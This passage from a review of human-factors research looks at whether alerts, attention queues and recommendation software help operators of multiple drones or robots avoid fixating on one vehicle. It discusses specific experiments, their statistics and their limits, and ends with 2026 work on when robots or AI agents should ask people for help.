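Finally, the operator has to switch vehicles. They may hear the alert, understand it and still decide to finish A's route first. Operators tend to stay with the ongoing task, as the STOM model predicts. Staying is sometimes the right decision, so even a good alert should not always make the operator switch.

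A slow response in an experiment could reflect trouble at any of these steps, or a deliberate choice to wait.

### Why use sound or touch?

People can look at only one panel at a time, but they can hear a sound or feel a vibration while looking at something else. Anesthesiologists already depend on this when they use a pulse oximeter, which beeps with each heartbeat at a pitch that indicates the blood oxygen level, so they can follow both without watching a screen.

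*Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators* (Donmez, Graham and Cummings, 2008) cites a meta-analysis of 43 studies in which adding sound or touch to a visual display improved performance overall. Sound helped most when people had a single task and a moderate workload, while touch helped most with several tasks and a high workload. The second situation is closer to that of an operator supervising a fleet with one drone in trouble.

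Touch alerts are also practical because drone operators' hearing is often occupied. Crews of the US Army's Shadow drone work in the back of a truck near noisy generators and listen to radio calls over headsets. In the Illinois experiments described earlier, an alarm with spoken instructions helped participants detect failures, but they were in a quiet laboratory, where alarms are easier to hear.

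### A sound that follows the drone

Most alarms stay silent until something crosses a limit. A continuous sound can instead change with the state of the vehicle, as an oximeter's tone changes with a patient's blood oxygen. In *Auditory Decision Aiding in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Donmez, Cummings and Graham (2009) tested whether a continuous sound worked better than a beep.

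The 39 participants were US military personnel, none of them drone operators. Each completed one attack mission with a single simulated drone and one with four. In each mission, wind blew drones off course four times and made them late for a target four times. Participants corrected the course by clicking a button that reset the drone's navigation, and dealt with lateness by skipping the target or asking for a delay. The four-drone mission spread the same eight events across the fleet, so participants had more vehicles to watch but no more problems to fix. They also had to click a button whenever they heard the word "push" in a recording of radio chatter.

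About half the participants heard a single beep when a drone left its course line. The others heard a continuous noise, like wind in an open-top car, that got stronger as the drone drifted. With four drones, the noise followed whichever one was furthest off course. For late arrivals, participants heard either another beep or a continuous organ-like chord. The chord changed when a drone was going to be late and stayed changed until the participant acted or the drone passed the target. The researchers tested all four combinations of sounds.

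Participants who heard the wind noise corrected course deviations 1.9 seconds faster than those who heard the beep, an improvement of 19%. The gain was similar with one drone and with four.

Part of this gain may have come from earlier warning, since the wind noise began to change while the drone was still drifting towards the edge of its line, whereas the beep sounded only after the drone had left it. The beep was also hard to hear. It lasted about eight thousandths of a second, and two-thirds of the people who had a beep for either kind of event said such alerts were hard to distinguish from background noise. The researchers had modeled their beeps on the ones in the Shadow's control station, so the comparison was realistic, but a longer or repeated beep might have narrowed the gap.

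The experiment also can't show whether either sound was better than the screen alone. The researchers left out a silent condition because drone operators already had audible alerts as standard.

Participants who heard the wind noise for course deviations became significantly slower at dealing with late arrivals when they went from one drone to four. Those who heard a beep for course deviations did not slow down significantly. Late-arrival responses were slowest when the wind noise was paired with a single beep for late arrivals, and Donmez and colleagues suspect that the noise drowned out the beep. When the late-arrival alert was a chord that continued until the participant dealt with it, responses were no slower than with beeps for both problems. The chord did not otherwise produce faster responses than a beep, so its main benefit seems to have been that people couldn't miss it.

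The slowdown with four drones may also come from having to find the right one, because none of the sounds identified it. The researchers doubted that operators would remember which sound belonged to which drone if each had its own. They cite earlier research, including a study of warnings for drivers, in which one general alarm worked better than several individual ones, particularly alongside a visual cue. A fleet could use a single sound with a flashing outline around the drone that needs help.

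### A buzzing wristband and an inflating vest

The 2008 pilot study tested touch alerts with the same simulator and four drones. Its 12 participants, most of them from the researchers' own laboratory, wore a wristband with five small motors that vibrated to signal course deviations and a vest with eight air bladders that inflated to signal late arrivals.

Each person tried two versions. In the continuous version, the wristband buzzed throughout the mission, more often and with more motors as a drone drifted further off course. One motor buzzed about every six seconds at three degrees off course, and three motors buzzed every two and a half seconds at nine degrees. The vest stayed inflated until the person responded or the drone went on to its next target. In the threshold version, all five motors buzzed for 0.6 seconds when a drone was ten degrees off course, and the vest inflated for two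 seconds when a drone was going to be late.

People corrected course deviations about 2.5 seconds faster with the continuous wristband (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.7 seconds). As with the wind noise, they had a head start because the buzzing increased well before the deviation reached ten degrees. For late arrivals, however, people responded 1.7 seconds faster to the brief squeeze than to the lasting one (0.3 to 3.2 seconds). The researchers concluded that continuous signals suit gradual changes and brief signals suit events that either happen or don't.

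The conclusion about brief signals depends on the researchers' decision to remove five very slow responses, of 34 to 42 seconds, as outliers. Four of the five were responses to the brief squeeze. There were only 92 late arrivals in all, so putting the five back would probably make responses to the brief squeeze slower on average than responses to the lasting one.

There were reasons to remove the slow responses. Three came from a person who could hardly feel the vest and who reported in one of those cases that it had not inflated at all. In another case, the vest was slow to inflate. But a 40-second response would also be expected from an operator who is absorbed in another drone and misses a two-second signal. For someone choosing an alert to counter tunneling, the occasional very slow response matters more than a difference of one or two seconds in the usual ones.

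The vest also failed to convey urgency. In the continuous version, four, six or eight bladders inflated for low-, medium- and high-priority targets, but most people noticed only that the vest had inflated and couldn't tell the levels apart.

Most participants preferred the threshold wristband, and some believed the constant buzzing slowed them down, although on average it made people faster. Their dislike still matters because missions last much longer than these tests did, and operators get no benefit from an alert they turn off. Several military participants in the sound experiment, including Air Force pilots, said they would not want to listen to continuous noise for hours every day.

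### When people watch the warnings

Some participants in the wristband study said they waited for a buzz or a squeeze before checking the screen. In the sound experiment, according to an early report that Donmez and colleagues reprint as an appendix, most participants did not look for drifting drones until they heard the alert. One participant who had already seen a drone drifting waited for the alert to confirm it.

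Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What's Wrong*, studied how warnings change the way people monitor robots. Twenty-one people, mainly university students, supervised three or six simulated robots at a time as they followed planned routes on a map. Every five seconds, the software sent a randomly chosen robot off its route. Unless the participant redirected it within six seconds, the robot either stopped or found its own way back. In half the trials, an orange warning appeared in a list of robots beside the map when one strayed, while in the other half participants had to spot the deviation on the map. Everyone completed all four combinations of robot count and warning condition, for two and a half minutes each.

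The warnings helped most with six robots. Participants redirected straying robots 2.1 seconds sooner on average, and the median number of robots that stopped fell from two to zero. With three robots, participants were one second faster, but the number of stops did not change significantly.

The warnings had little effect on the overall score. Each robot earned ten points for every second on its route, five while straying and none while stopped, so a perfect score with six robots was 9,000. The warnings added about 170 points, or 2%. With three robots, they made no significant difference.

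More than half the participants said that when they had warnings, they mostly watched the list and used the map only to steer robots back. One participant reported losing track of the other robots because they dealt with each warning immediately and then found that another robot had strayed. Bahodi and colleagues conclude that explicit alerts made people more likely to fixate on the alerts and lose their overview of the robots.

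This evidence comes from interviews. The researchers did not track anyone's eyes or test what participants knew about the robots they were not handling. Six participants also preferred the map even when they had warnings.

Watching the list was also a good strategy in this game. The only possible problems were a robot straying or stopping, and the list showed both reliably. Participants who scanned the map more would have learned little that could earn points. Nothing more important was happening elsewhere, so keeping attention on the list was not tunneling.

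The habit would become dangerous if a robot had a problem that the software could not detect. For example, a farm robot might follow its route perfectly towards a person lying in the crop. The list would show the robot as normal, and an operator who had stopped looking at the map would have no reason to check. An experiment could include a few such events, visible on the map but absent from the list, and compare how many people noticed them with and without warnings for other problems.

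None of these three experiments did that, so their gains are mostly limited to the events the alerts announced. In the sound experiment, the type of alert did not significantly affect workload ratings or the number of radio calls people caught, and the wind noise made people slower at dealing with the other kind of problem. In the wristband study, workload and radio calls did not differ between the two versions either. Participants in the 2024 study found looking for important information less tiring with warnings, but nobody has shown that operators use the effort they save to check on the rest of the fleet.

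Five of the participants suggested putting the warnings on the map itself. This might reduce the problem, because an operator who looked at a warning would also see the robots around it, but Bahodi and colleagues have not tested the idea.

These experiments are less informative about emergencies. Resetting a drone's navigation took one click, and redirecting a robot took a few. No operator was several minutes into a difficult repair when the alert came, so they had little reason to resist switching.

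### False alarms and misses

The alerts in these experiments were almost always correct, apart from the faults with the vest. Real fault detectors make mistakes, and their designers must choose which kind of mistake the detector makes more often. For example, a low temperature limit catches nearly every failing motor but raises false alarms on hot afternoons, while a high limit avoids those alarms but misses some failures.

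When faults are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. In this example, software checks each of three unwatched drones once a minute for about 11 hours, which makes 2,000 checks. Ten of those checks are made while a drone has a fault. The sensitive setting catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of the checks on healthy drones. The strict setting catches 70% of faults and raises a false alarm in 0.2% of the checks on healthy drones.

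| Setting | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 | 1 | 40 | 18% |
| Strict | 7 | 3 | 4 | 64% |

With 199 healthy checks for every faulty one, a 2% error rate produces about four false alarms for each real fault.

The operator's response to an alert should depend on the last column. With the sensitive setting, an operator who needs another 20 seconds to move drone A clear of a power line may be right to finish first, because the alert about B is probably false. Ignored alerts in a log are therefore weak evidence of tunneling unless the log also records how reliable those alerts were.

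Each false alarm also interrupts work on A. If looking at B takes ten seconds and resuming work on A takes another 20, the sensitive setting's 40 false alarms take up 20 minutes over the 11 hours, compared with two minutes for the strict setting. The sensitive setting also alerts the operator to two more faults, which is worth the extra time if either fault could cause a crash.

The sensitive setting loses its advantage if false alarms lead operators to ignore alerts. An operator who responds promptly to only 70% of its alerts will deal with about six of the ten faults in time, while one who responds promptly to every alert from the strict setting will deal with seven.

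Tunneling makes a miss more serious. An operator who looks at every drone once a minute will soon find a fault that the software missed, but one who is absorbed in A may not find it for ten minutes. This is a reason to accept more false alarms, and some experimental evidence supports doing so. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on a simultaneous task. The paper concludes that systems prone to misses appear to harm performance. Its ratio is far below the 40 false alarms per miss of the sensitive setting above, so the result doesn't justify accepting an unlimited number of false alarms.

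The paper also calls for more research on likelihood alerts, which indicate how likely a fault is. B's panel might show amber for a possible fault and red for a near-certain one. An operator working on A could then leave an amber alert until a convenient moment.

Researchers distinguish compliance with an alerting system, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance on it, which is assuming that all is well when no alert sounds. False alarms should mainly weaken compliance, and misses should mainly weaken reliance. For a fleet, slightly less reliance could be useful, because an operator who doesn't fully trust the system to report every problem has a reason to keep checking the other vehicles.

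A 2010 book chapter, *Imperfect reliability in unmanned air vehicle supervision and control*, and an earlier Illinois simulation both examine mistakes of this kind in drone control. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) compared people who had no automated monitor with people who had a perfect one or one that was only 60% reliable. One of the unreliable versions was biased towards false alerts. The researchers also recorded where people looked, which is the right measure for separating reliance from compliance, because people who look at the gauges less when they have a monitor are relying on it, whatever they do when an alert sounds.

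An alert can also be accurate but unnecessary. In the 2024 study, some straying robots would have found their own way back, but about four in five participants said they tried to redirect robots themselves. They couldn't tell which robots would recover, and one suggested displaying the probability of recovery. A drone fleet could produce many such alerts if gusts regularly push drones off course and the autopilots correct them within seconds. The operator would then keep leaving A for problems that were about to disappear.

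### Chimes on a schedule

Some alerts prompt the operator to pay attention whether or not a vehicle has a fault. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) tested them in long, quiet missions in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. The idea came from an earlier study in which the second-best performer was distracted about 45% of the time but regularly switched attention back to the vehicles. That person did about as well as the best performer, who was distracted only 10% of the time. If the regular switching explained this result, a chime might help other operators do the same.

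Nine students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with chimes and one without. They searched for six targets and destroyed the hostile ones. The required work took about 2% of the time, and the students could read, eat, talk to each other or use their laptops. The chimes sounded like a doorbell, and their frequency rose and fell on a fixed schedule over the four hours.

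The chimes did not significantly change the students' scores, how much they used the controls, or how they divided their attention, though average scores were somewhat lower with them. Some students said the chimes confused them, because they were already working on the vehicles and couldn't see why the chimes had sounded.

One reason for the lack of effect is that there was little distraction to reduce. The students were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier study.

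Mkrtchyan and colleagues see a possible benefit for the most distracted student, the only one whose attention rose and fell with the frequency of the chimes. He scored above the group average with the chimes and below it without them. But his own score was lower with the chimes, and he beat the average only because the others' scores fell by more. The session with the chimes was also his first, so he had less practice. And when nine people are tested separately at the usual 5% level, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least one will show a significant correlation by luck. The result is a reason to test the chimes on easily distracted people, as the researchers propose, but it is weak evidence that the chimes help them.

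Loss of attention doesn't necessarily slow people's responses, either. *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* describes another four-hour experiment, in which people had to act only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Over time they became less able to stay focused on the task, but they generally reacted faster to system-generated events.

Even if scheduled chimes did help bored operators, they might not help in an emergency. Almost any reminder to look at the screen is useful to a bored operator and interrupts nothing important. But an operator who has tunneled on drone A is already looking at the screen and working hard, and could respond to a general call for attention by concentrating even harder on A.

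A scheduled chime also interrupts the work on A whether or not another drone needs anything. If four chimes sound during a ten-minute repair, and the operator takes 10 seconds to check the fleet and 20 to resume the repair each time, A gets its fix two minutes later. That delay may be worthwhile if the other drones have little safe flying time left, but not if they are all safe for the next half hour. A chime that sounded only when the operator had left a drone unchecked for too long would avoid needless interruptions, but the system would need some way to tell when that had happened.

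## Queues and advice that choose the next vehicle

When several vehicles raise alerts at once, the operator still has to decide which to help first. An operator who has spent five minutes absorbed in drone A may decide badly, because they know little about the others by then. Software can recommend the next vehicle or choose it outright. Researchers have tried both, and the first attempts did less well than queueing theory had predicted.

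### Vehicles in a waiting line

Queueing theory treats the operator as a server, like the only cashier in a shop, and each vehicle's request for help as a job. The order in which the operator takes jobs changes how long the vehicles wait, even though the total work stays the same.

Suppose drones A, B and C send help requests within the same second, in that order. A needs 150 seconds of the operator's time, B needs 60 and C needs 30.

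| Order | A waits | B waits | C waits | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out (A, B, C) | 0 s | 150 s | 210 s | 120 s |
| Shortest job first (C, B, A) | 90 s | 30 s | 0 s | 40 s |

The operator finishes after four minutes either way. Shortest-job-first gives a lower average wait because every vehicle further back waits for the job at the front. Wherever a longer job comes directly before a shorter one, swapping them reduces the total wait. In the first row, if B went ahead of A, B would wait 150 seconds less and A only 60 seconds more, while C's wait would stay the same. Repeating such swaps puts the jobs in order from shortest to longest, so no other order has a lower average wait.

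The rule doesn't account for danger. If A is losing height over a busy road, each second it waits may do far more harm than each second C waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* mentions a remedy from 1956, Smith's rule, which gives each job a weight for how much its delay matters. The operator should divide each job's weight by its length and start with the highest result. In the example, A should go first if delaying it does more than five times as much harm per second as delaying either of the others.

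Shortest-job-first also ignores deadlines. If A will enter an airport's approach path in 60 seconds, the operator will get to it 30 seconds too late. Taking C, then A, then B would reach A in time, although the average wait would rise to 70 seconds. The rule also ignores the time it takes to return to an interrupted job, because it assumes that the operator finishes each job before starting another. Finally, a long job can wait indefinitely. If a new 30-second request arrived every 30 seconds, the operator would never get to A, and would neglect it as badly as if they had tunneled on another drone.

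Even where only waiting time matters, the calculation assumes that a repair takes no longer when software picks the vehicle than when the operator does. Lewis, Chien and colleagues call this the attention scheduling hypothesis in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. The hypothesis is that a system can closely direct people's attention without making them think less efficiently.

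### Open queues against single alarms

The researchers, from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, tested the hypothesis in two experiments. Participants supervised simulated wheeled robots that followed planned routes through an office-like building. The participants' main task was to find disaster victims in the robots' camera pictures, which appeared as a row of small images above a map. When they spotted a victim, they had to select the robot that had sent the picture, work out where it was and which way its camera pointed, and mark the victim on the map. Robots also failed at set points along their routes, and participants then had to drive them by hand to their next waypoint.

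*Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011) first reported the results of the earlier experiment. It had 31 participants, one of whom was left out of the analysis because of a computer crash. Each supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions, each with a different display. One display had no alarms, so participants had to spot failures on the map or in the pictures. Another, the open queue, listed every robot in a panel and marked those in trouble in yellow. The third, the first-in-first-out queue, showed one alarm at a time, and the next appeared only after the participant had fixed the current robot or given it up as dead.

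All the failures were equally hard to fix, so the order of repairs should not have mattered. If software can direct attention without drawbacks, the two queues should have worked equally well.

| Total per session | No alarms | Open queue | First in, first out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect faults | 1,210 s | 933 s | 1,120 s |
| Neglect time | 1,629 s | 1,741 s | 1,887 s |
| Time to select a robot with a victim in view | 1,559 s | 1,303 s | 1,548 s |

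A session lasted only 900 seconds, so these figures must add up the times for different robots or events. Participants detected faults 23% faster with the open queue than without alarms (p = 0.021). With the first-in-first-out queue they were 7% faster, which was not a significant difference. They were also significantly quicker to select a robot that had a victim in view with the open queue than with either of the other displays, although the panel gave no information about victims. The number of victims found, the area searched, and participants' ratings of their workload were about the same with all three displays.

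These differences are modest. The significant p-values lie between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would survive a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers also report one measure inconsistently. In their text, participants with the open queue took 17.6 seconds to mark a victim after selecting the robot, compared with 14.9 seconds without alarms, but their summary table lists the open queue as faster.

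Neglect time was shortest without alarms and significantly longer with the first-in-first-out queue, but this difference does not necessarily indicate fixation. Participants without alarms took longest to notice faults. They probably had to keep visiting robots to check on them, which would shorten neglect time without getting failed robots fixed sooner.

The second experiment appeared in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012). Thirty people each supervised eight robots, which could now fail in four ways: getting stuck, responding to commands two or three seconds late, sending a frozen camera picture, or no longer updating their position on the map. Ten other people had tried the repairs beforehand, and they took longest on map failures and least time on stuck robots and frozen cameras. The researchers used these times to build a shortest-job-first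 queue, which in theory should have performed best. It replaced the display without alarms.

| Average per session | Open queue | Shortest job first | First in, first out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims in view but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False marks on the map | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Total time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |

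The number of victims found hardly differed among the three displays (p = 0.90). The open queue did slightly better than shortest-job-first on failures fixed and marking time, but not significantly so. Participants with the first-in-first-out queue fixed significantly fewer failures than those with the open queue. However, participants found the open queue more frustrating than either single-alarm queue.

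On task performance, shortest-job-first was significantly better than the open queue only in missed victims (13 versus 15), and participants with first-in-first-out missed the fewest. Lewis and colleagues suggest that participants with the open queue spent attention on monitoring and choosing robots, which left less for the camera pictures.

Another possibility is that the open queue brought more victims into view. Participants either marked or missed each victim who appeared on camera. Since they marked about the same number with each display, the robots must have passed about four more victims with the open queue than with first-in-first-out. The robots also traveled further with the open queue, 321 meters compared with 293, though that difference was not significant on its own. So participants may have missed fewer victims with the single-alarm queues partly because more of their robots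 were standing still.

In 2012 the researchers emphasized that shortest-job-first was statistically indistinguishable from the best display on every measure except missed victims, and they concluded that software can schedule attention effectively. Two years later, Lewis and colleagues wrote that the two experiments together failed to confirm the hypothesis. The data fit both descriptions, because shortest-job-first did no clear harm but did not produce the gain expected from theory.

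The experiment may have left little room for improvement. The order of repairs matters only when at least two robots are waiting, and participants fixed about one failure every 50 seconds. Lewis and colleagues do not report how often two or more robots were waiting. Some participants with the open queue may also have already chosen the quickest repairs.

### Is it harder to switch when told to?

One explanation from Lewis and colleagues is that operators who choose the next robot themselves can wait for a convenient moment or pick a robot whose surroundings they remember. When they follow a queue, they have to find the robot on the map and work out its situation from scratch. The researchers also suggest that participants may have ignored some alarms that conflicted with their own plans.

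The experiments can't separate the effect of choice from the effect of information. The open queue let participants choose and also showed them the condition of the whole team, while a single alarm did neither. A display that listed every alarm but required operators to follow a set order would help separate the two effects.

The times for marking victims suggest that information mattered. In the second experiment, participants took much longer to mark a victim after selecting the robot when they had the first-in-first-out queue. But they chose which robots to select for this job whichever queue they had, so the delay is easier to explain by a poor overview of the team than by difficulty obeying an instruction. Frequent forced switches could still have contributed to the poor overview.

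In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested a narrower version of their account, the possibility that single-alarm queues sent people to more distant robots, whose surroundings were less familiar. They measured the straight-line distance between each robot a participant selected and the one before it. In the first experiment, the average was 23.1 with the open queue and 22.7 with first-in-first-out (the paper gives no unit). In the second, it was 42.6 with the open queue, 43.0 with shortest-job-first and 45.4 with first-in-first-out. The queues did not differ significantly in either experiment.

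The abstract nevertheless suggests that nearness may help people who choose the next vehicle themselves, but the discussion rejects distance as the explanation and says that the cause "remains unsolved". The analysis could still have missed a small effect of distance, because it included every switch, even those people made to look at a victim, which would dilute any difference in the switches that followed an alarm.

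*Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared the open queue with shortest-job-first when the automation was 90% or 50% reliable. Performance was equivalent with the two queues, which suggests that following instructions causes little net loss in performance. The result can't show whether following instructions does any harm, because the better order of repairs could have offset it.

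Both single-alarm queues took away the participants' choice, but only first-in-first-out led to significantly fewer repairs than the open queue. Lack of choice therefore can't fully explain the shortfall, and the order of repairs probably mattered too. In the first experiment, where order could not matter, the only significant difference between the open queue and first-in-first-out was in the time to select a robot with a victim in view (p = 0.041), which is weak evidence that people switch less efficiently when software chooses for them.

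Imposed switches may strain people even when their performance does not suffer. *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, by Dahiya, Cai and colleagues, describes a study in which 39 people watched video from four or nine robots and reported faults. Notifications sometimes called participants away to answer questions about a possibly faulty robot or to retype a message to a colleague. Neither interruption significantly changed the percentage of faults participants reported or how quickly they responded, but both raised their workload ratings, the message more than the questions.

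The response times are less reassuring than they seem because they leave out time that a failed robot in a fleet would spend waiting. If a robot failed during an interruption, the researchers started the clock only when the participant returned to monitoring, to avoid counting the interruption itself.

### Computing where attention should go

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (2010, in print 2011), Crandall, Cummings and colleagues tried to work out which robot was best to help at each moment. They used the eight-minute maze mission described earlier, scored as objects collected minus robots lost.

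The researchers built a four-part simulation from data on 16 people who had done the mission without advice. Two parts describe how a robot's situation changes while the operator works on it and while the operator neglects it. The other two describe how long the operator takes to pick the next robot and which one they pick. To look for a better way of dividing attention, the researchers changed the rule for picking robots and left everything else as observed.

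To keep the search manageable, the researchers sorted robots into five situations, such as needing a destination or needing a new route. Robots that were making good progress always came last, which left 24 possible priority orders for the other four situations. Each of the eight minutes could have its own order, so there were about 110 billion possible plans. They searched these with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It simulated 35 plans, kept the best two, and filled the next generation by altering or recombining plans picked mostly from the better ones. It then repeated the process.

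In the best plan found, the operator gave low priority to sending robots into the building during the last three minutes, which would have corrected a common mistake by people with eight robots. The simulation predicted that operators who followed the plan would score nearly three points more, collecting more than one extra object and losing fewer than half as many robots.

Twelve new participants then did the mission with eight robots in three modes. In manual mode, they chose robots themselves. Guided mode highlighted the robots that the plan recommended, but participants could pick any robot. In automatic mode, the software picked the robot when they clicked "Next", although they could switch off a suggestion they didn't want.

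The predicted gain did not appear. Scores did not differ significantly among the modes (p = 0.61), and the average score was lowest in automatic mode. Participants' choices matched the plan about 50% of the time in manual mode, 60% in guided mode and more than 95% in automatic mode. Random choices would have matched the plan 30% of the time.

Participants spent an average of 1.6 seconds longer on each robot in automatic mode than in manual mode. The researchers think participants needed the extra time to understand the situation of a robot they had not chosen. These delays add up because a mission consists of many short interactions. When the researchers put the longer times into the simulation, it predicted the numbers of objects collected and robots lost reasonably well.

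This evidence that people work more slowly when software chooses for them is more direct than the evidence from the Pittsburgh experiments. However, Crandall and colleagues report no statistical test of the 1.6-second difference, and fitting a model to known results is easier than predicting results in advance.

The simulation's predictions were also sensitive to a small change in equipment. Between the two studies, a computer upgrade made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive. Participants had to find a city on a map as part of the mission, and the upgrade cut the average search from 20 seconds to 15. The original predictions no longer matched people's scores, so the researchers had to put the new search times into the simulation before they could assess it.

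They say that model predictions should "guide rather than dictate" where operators look, mainly because of this fragility. Operators can compensate for a bad recommendation only if they are free to ignore it. The plan contained at least one doubtful recommendation. It gave high priority to changing robots' routes in the first minute, and the researchers could not see why that would help.

Eight of the 12 participants liked guided mode best, and eight liked automatic mode least, often because they couldn't select the robot they wanted. Several said the highlighting drew their attention to a robot they might otherwise have missed, which is the help an operator absorbed in one robot needs.

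But guided mode did not measurably improve scores either. Participants mostly followed their own judgment, and three-quarters did not consider the recommendations ideal or important. They rated their workload lower in automatic mode than in the other two modes. The argument for guidance therefore depends on people's preferences and the weaknesses of the model. With 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from either kind of help.

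None of the three modes could stop an operator from staying too long with one robot. Even in automatic mode, the software picked a new robot only after the operator clicked "Next". The single-alarm queues had the same weakness and could make tunneling worse, because an operator who spent five minutes on one failed robot would see no alarms from other robots until they finished the repair.

### Copying the operator's own choices

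*Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) relies on a person's own preferences instead of calculating the best plan. Its software learns which robots that person prefers to help when there are few enough to watch, then applies those preferences to a larger fleet.

1. The operator drives one robot while the software records what they do. Each robot will later drive itself by finding the most similar recorded situation and doing what the operator did there.
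2. The operator supervises four robots and chooses freely which one to drive. The software records each choice and the state of all four robots at that moment.
3. The software trains a small neural network to give every robot a score based on its state. Training adjusts the network until the scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
4. The operator supervises 12 robots. At regular intervals, the software scores all of them and puts the operator in control of the one with the highest score.

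The third step needs a formula that turns scores into probabilities. The researchers use the Luce choice model:

probability of choosing robot i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all robots

If three robots have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model predicts that the operator will choose them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

The Luce model compares robots with each other. If two robots are stuck and the operator helps A, the model infers only that A needed help more than B. A simpler method that only separates situations where the operator stepped in from those where they didn't would treat B's situation as one that needs no help. In simulations with an artificial operator, the software's top choice agreed with the operator's true priorities 79% of the time with the Luce model and 32% with the simpler method.

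Swamy and colleagues also tested their method on 12 people, who each supervised 12 robots in a video game environment with hazards and health packs. Participants sometimes chose which robot to drive and sometimes let the software choose. Teams scored significantly higher when the software chose (p < 0.001). Participants also found the robots easier to guide in that condition, rating ease at an average of 4.5 out of 7, compared with 2.9 when they chose for themselves. They felt more successful too, but that difference was no longer significant once they had seen their scores.

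In a pilot study, the researchers highlighted the recommended robot instead of switching to it automatically. Users tended to find this confusing and preferred automatic switching. Crandall and colleagues' participants had the opposite preference, and they did not score better when the software chose for them.

Several differences between the studies might explain this. Swamy's participants watched 12 robots instead of eight, and the software imitated their own priorities rather than imposing someone else's plan. Steering a robot around a hazard also requires less background knowledge than judging whether it has time to collect another object, so participants may have needed less time to understand each robot after a switch. Neither study tested these explanations.

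Unlike the "Next" button, the software in *Scaled Autonomy* also limited how long people stayed with a robot, because it chose again every 15 time steps. That makes it the closest of these systems to a remedy for tunneling. But it could choose the same robot repeatedly. Its score depended only on the robot's position, direction and health, not on how long the operator had neglected the others.

Software that imitates an operator can also copy bad habits. If an operator supervising four robots fixates on those stuck in corners, the software will learn to give such robots high scores. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that when a person's priorities are flawed, their method can at best match those priorities.

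They also tried the method on up to three real robots driving laps around obstacles, and the team again did better when the software chose. The only operator was one of the researchers, so the trial shows that the method can run on real machines but is weak evidence of how much it would help other people.

### Planning ahead in simulation

Other software predicts what will happen if the operator helps one robot or another. Rosenfeld and colleagues built an advising agent of this kind in 2017. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and recommends which robot a single operator should help. The drawback is that the number of possibilities grows very quickly with the number of steps and operators.

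Dahiya and colleagues model delivery robots that pass through a series of waypoints. A robot may get stuck at any waypoint and stays stuck until an operator helps. A robot with seven waypoints can be working or stuck at each one, or finished, which makes 15 possible states. Nine such robots have about 38 billion combined states, too many for a planner to consider separately.

The researchers treat the problem as a "restless bandit". A bandit is a slot machine, and the basic problem is how to divide a limited number of plays among several of them. Here the robots take the place of the slot machines, and they are "restless" because their states can change while nobody is attending to them.

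This lets the software consider each robot separately. Suppose there is a fee for each time step of help. Help may be worth a large fee for a robot stuck in a pothole but not even a small one for a robot on easy pavement. A robot's Whittle index is the fee at which helping and not helping are equally good. One operator should help the robot with the highest index, and two operators should help the two robots with the highest indices.

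The method works only if raising the fee never makes help worthwhile in a state where it was not at a lower fee. This condition held in 94.0% to 99.9% of random test cases, depending on how much weight the model gave to the future.

In simulations, the index came close to the best possible plan and did better than looking one or two steps ahead. With nine robots and three operators, the index took about two millionths of a second to compute, while looking two steps ahead took about 62 seconds.

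Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022), in *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, scheduled an operator's help for robots that can do everything alone but work faster with help, aiming for the last robot to finish as early as possible. Their algorithm finds the robot due to finish last and assigns the operator to the task that would save it the most time. When this stops helping, the algorithm looks for gaps in which the operator would be waiting for another robot and tries to get that robot ready sooner. In more than 90% of small simulated cases, the resulting finish time was within 5% of the best possible.

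Neither team tested its method with people. Dahiya and colleagues assume that each robot's chances of success and failure are known, while Cai and colleagues assume that the length of every task is known. Both also assume that operators follow the software's instructions and lose no time switching between robots.

The last assumption, that switching takes no time, is the most doubtful for a fleet. A plan based on it could move an operator between drones far too often if each return takes 20 seconds. In Crandall and colleagues' study, an extra 1.6 seconds per robot helped eliminate a gain that had looked substantial in simulation.

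### Requests for help in 2026

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* models agents that may find an answer on their own while waiting for a person to reply. A drone might likewise regain its radio link while its request is still in the queue. This possibility changes how software should order the questions, because some will no longer need a person by the time one is free. The paper proposes estimating the loss that one agent's question causes another by solving each pair of tasks exactly.

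*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes software that learns when a robot should interrupt a person, mainly when the robot seems unlikely to recover alone. In a user study, the software raised fewer alerts than a fixed threshold, and performance was better. Participants also had to classify objects, and they said alerts were most useful when they were busy with that task. This resembles an operator absorbed in one vehicle, except that the competing task was not another vehicle's emergency. Trust in the robot and ratings of the alerts' usefulness did not differ significantly between the versions.

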